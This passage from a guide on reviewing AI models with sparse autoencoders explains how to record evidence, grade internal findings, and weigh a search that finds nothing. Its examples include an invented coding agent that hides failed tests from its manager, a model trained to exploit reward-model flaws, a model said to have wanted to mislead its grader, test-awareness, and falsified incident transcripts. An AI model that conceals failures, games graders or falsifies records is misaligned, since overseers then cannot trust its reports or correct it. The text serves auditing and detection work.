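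Henry concludes that, as far as the published reports show, nobody looked inside the model. That doesn't mean tools for looking inside it would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier if it had been running. But the falsified transcripts are a good reason to have a second source of evidence. A reviewer who wants one should agree with the developer in advance that it will keep the exact model involved in any incident and be able to run it again.

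### The record a reviewer should leave

Yoo notes that professional assurance standards require auditors to connect each conclusion to sufficient and appropriate evidence. A screenshot of a feature page alone does not meet that requirement for a dashboard finding.

The table gives a record for the invented coding agent described earlier, which hid a failed test in 40 of 100 runs:

| What to record | Entry |
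|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, chat version, system prompt, sampling settings |
| SAE | File and version, layer 24, feature 8,841, label "concealing a mistake" as it read on the day |
| Prompts and seeds | 100 runs used for the search, 100 newly worded runs kept back, and the random seed for each |
| Strength sweep | 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the typical activation length in both directions, and a clamp at the average for honest runs |
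| Controls | 20 random directions of matched size, and 50 unrelated coding tasks |
| Features examined | 46 opened, 45 discarded, with a reason for each |
| Raw samples | Every reply, including broken ones |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Written beforehand: random directions lower the count to 25 or less, or the agent fails more of the unrelated tasks |

Findings can depend on which layer a reviewer inspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders at two layers of the model from Anthropic's first auditing game, which had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Descriptions from the layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the flaws of reward models. Descriptions from the layer two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not what connected them. A reviewer who searched the later layer and recorded only "no sign of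 a hidden objective" would have left out the most important detail of the search, which was the layer.

The autoencoder's training stage matters too, because mentions of reward models rose sharply halfway through training and then dropped, and the researchers do not know why. A record needs at least the details that Lin and Chanin use to identify each autoencoder on Neuronpedia, which are who trained it and the layer it reads, such as layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Autoencoders also generate descriptions partly at random, so the record should include every description generated at a token, not just the most striking one.

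The number of discarded features lets a reader judge how easily the reported one could have looked suspicious by chance.

If the evidence changes during a review, the record should keep both versions. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

### Grading a claim

Internal evidence comes in several strengths, and a review should state which one it has. Four grades cover most cases, and the coding agent's finding can pass through all of them:

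| Grade | Evidence for the finding | What the reviewer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | The feature was active in 31 of the 40 runs in which the agent hid a failed test | Something to investigate |
| Correlated | In the 100 runs kept back, it was active in 33 of 42 concealments and 9 of 58 honest reports | The feature helps to pick out runs with concealment |
| Causal under steering | Clamping it to its level in honest runs cut concealments from 40 to 12 in 100, against 38 for random directions, and unrelated tasks were unaffected | The direction contributes to concealment |
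| Confirmed in unsteered behaviour | The feature was strongest on an instruction saying that a manager would see the results. Without that sentence, the unsteered agent hid 28 failures in 200 runs instead of 78 | Telling the agent that a manager will see the results makes it more likely to hide failures |

The last result is a difference of 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 33. To check whether any shorter prompt would help, the reviewer also deleted an unrelated sentence. The agent then hid 76 failures in 200 runs. Another team could repeat this test without an SAE, and the conclusion would stand even if the feature's label were wrong.

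The evidence in Anthropic's cases ranges from seen to causal under steering. The claim that Mythos Preview wanted to mislead its grader counts only as seen, because it rests on descriptions of one transcript. The claim that Opus 4.6 has unspoken awareness of tests counts as correlated, because the measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use and tended to fall when prompts became more realistic. The effect of reward on odd and even numbers counts as causal under steering, but only for one artificial prompt.

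The claim closest to the top grade concerns the English prompt, mentioned earlier, that an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply. The user's mention of vodka might have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. They then found the mismatched training examples, so the evidence no longer depends on the descriptions, although retraining the model without those examples would be a more complete test.

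The grade of evidence a reviewer needs depends on the decision. A feature that has only been seen can justify another week of testing, since a false alarm does little harm. A developer who wants to use internal evidence as a reason to release a model should meet a higher standard, because a mistake would affect everyone who uses the model.

### When nothing alarming turns up

Many reviews will end without any suspicious features. How reassuring that is depends on how often the search would have found a real problem. Let $p$ be the probability of a problem before the search, $d$ the chance that the search detects a problem that exists, and $f$ the chance that it raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

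$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If a model has a 5% probability of being unsafe, an empty result from a search that detects one problem in five and never raises a false alarm lowers that probability only to 4.0%. If the search also raises a false alarm on one safe model in five, the probability stays at 5%, because an empty result is then equally likely for safe and unsafe models. With the same false-alarm rate, an empty result from a search that detects 60% of problems lowers the probability only to about 2.6%.

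Detection rates may be lowest for the most important problems. An SAE trained on general text gave auditors of the reward-exploiting model a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's planted biases, but no feature for the idea that connected the biases. SAEs did not reliably improve the auditors' success in any set-up that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried.

A reviewer can estimate $d$ with a small auditing game, running the same search on copies of the model in which a colleague has planted hidden behaviours. Suppose the search finds 6 of 10. The true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%, which puts the probability of a problem between about 4.6% and 0.8%. Planted behaviours are often easier to find than natural ones, so the probability of a problem is likely towards the higher end of that range.

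When a search finds no deceptive features, the review should report how much was searched and how many planted behaviours the same search found. For example, it could say, "We searched 200 transcripts at one layer and found nothing, and the same search found 6 of 10 planted behaviours." Without these numbers, the people deciding on the release can't judge how much reassurance to take from the result, because it could have come from a few hours of browsing.
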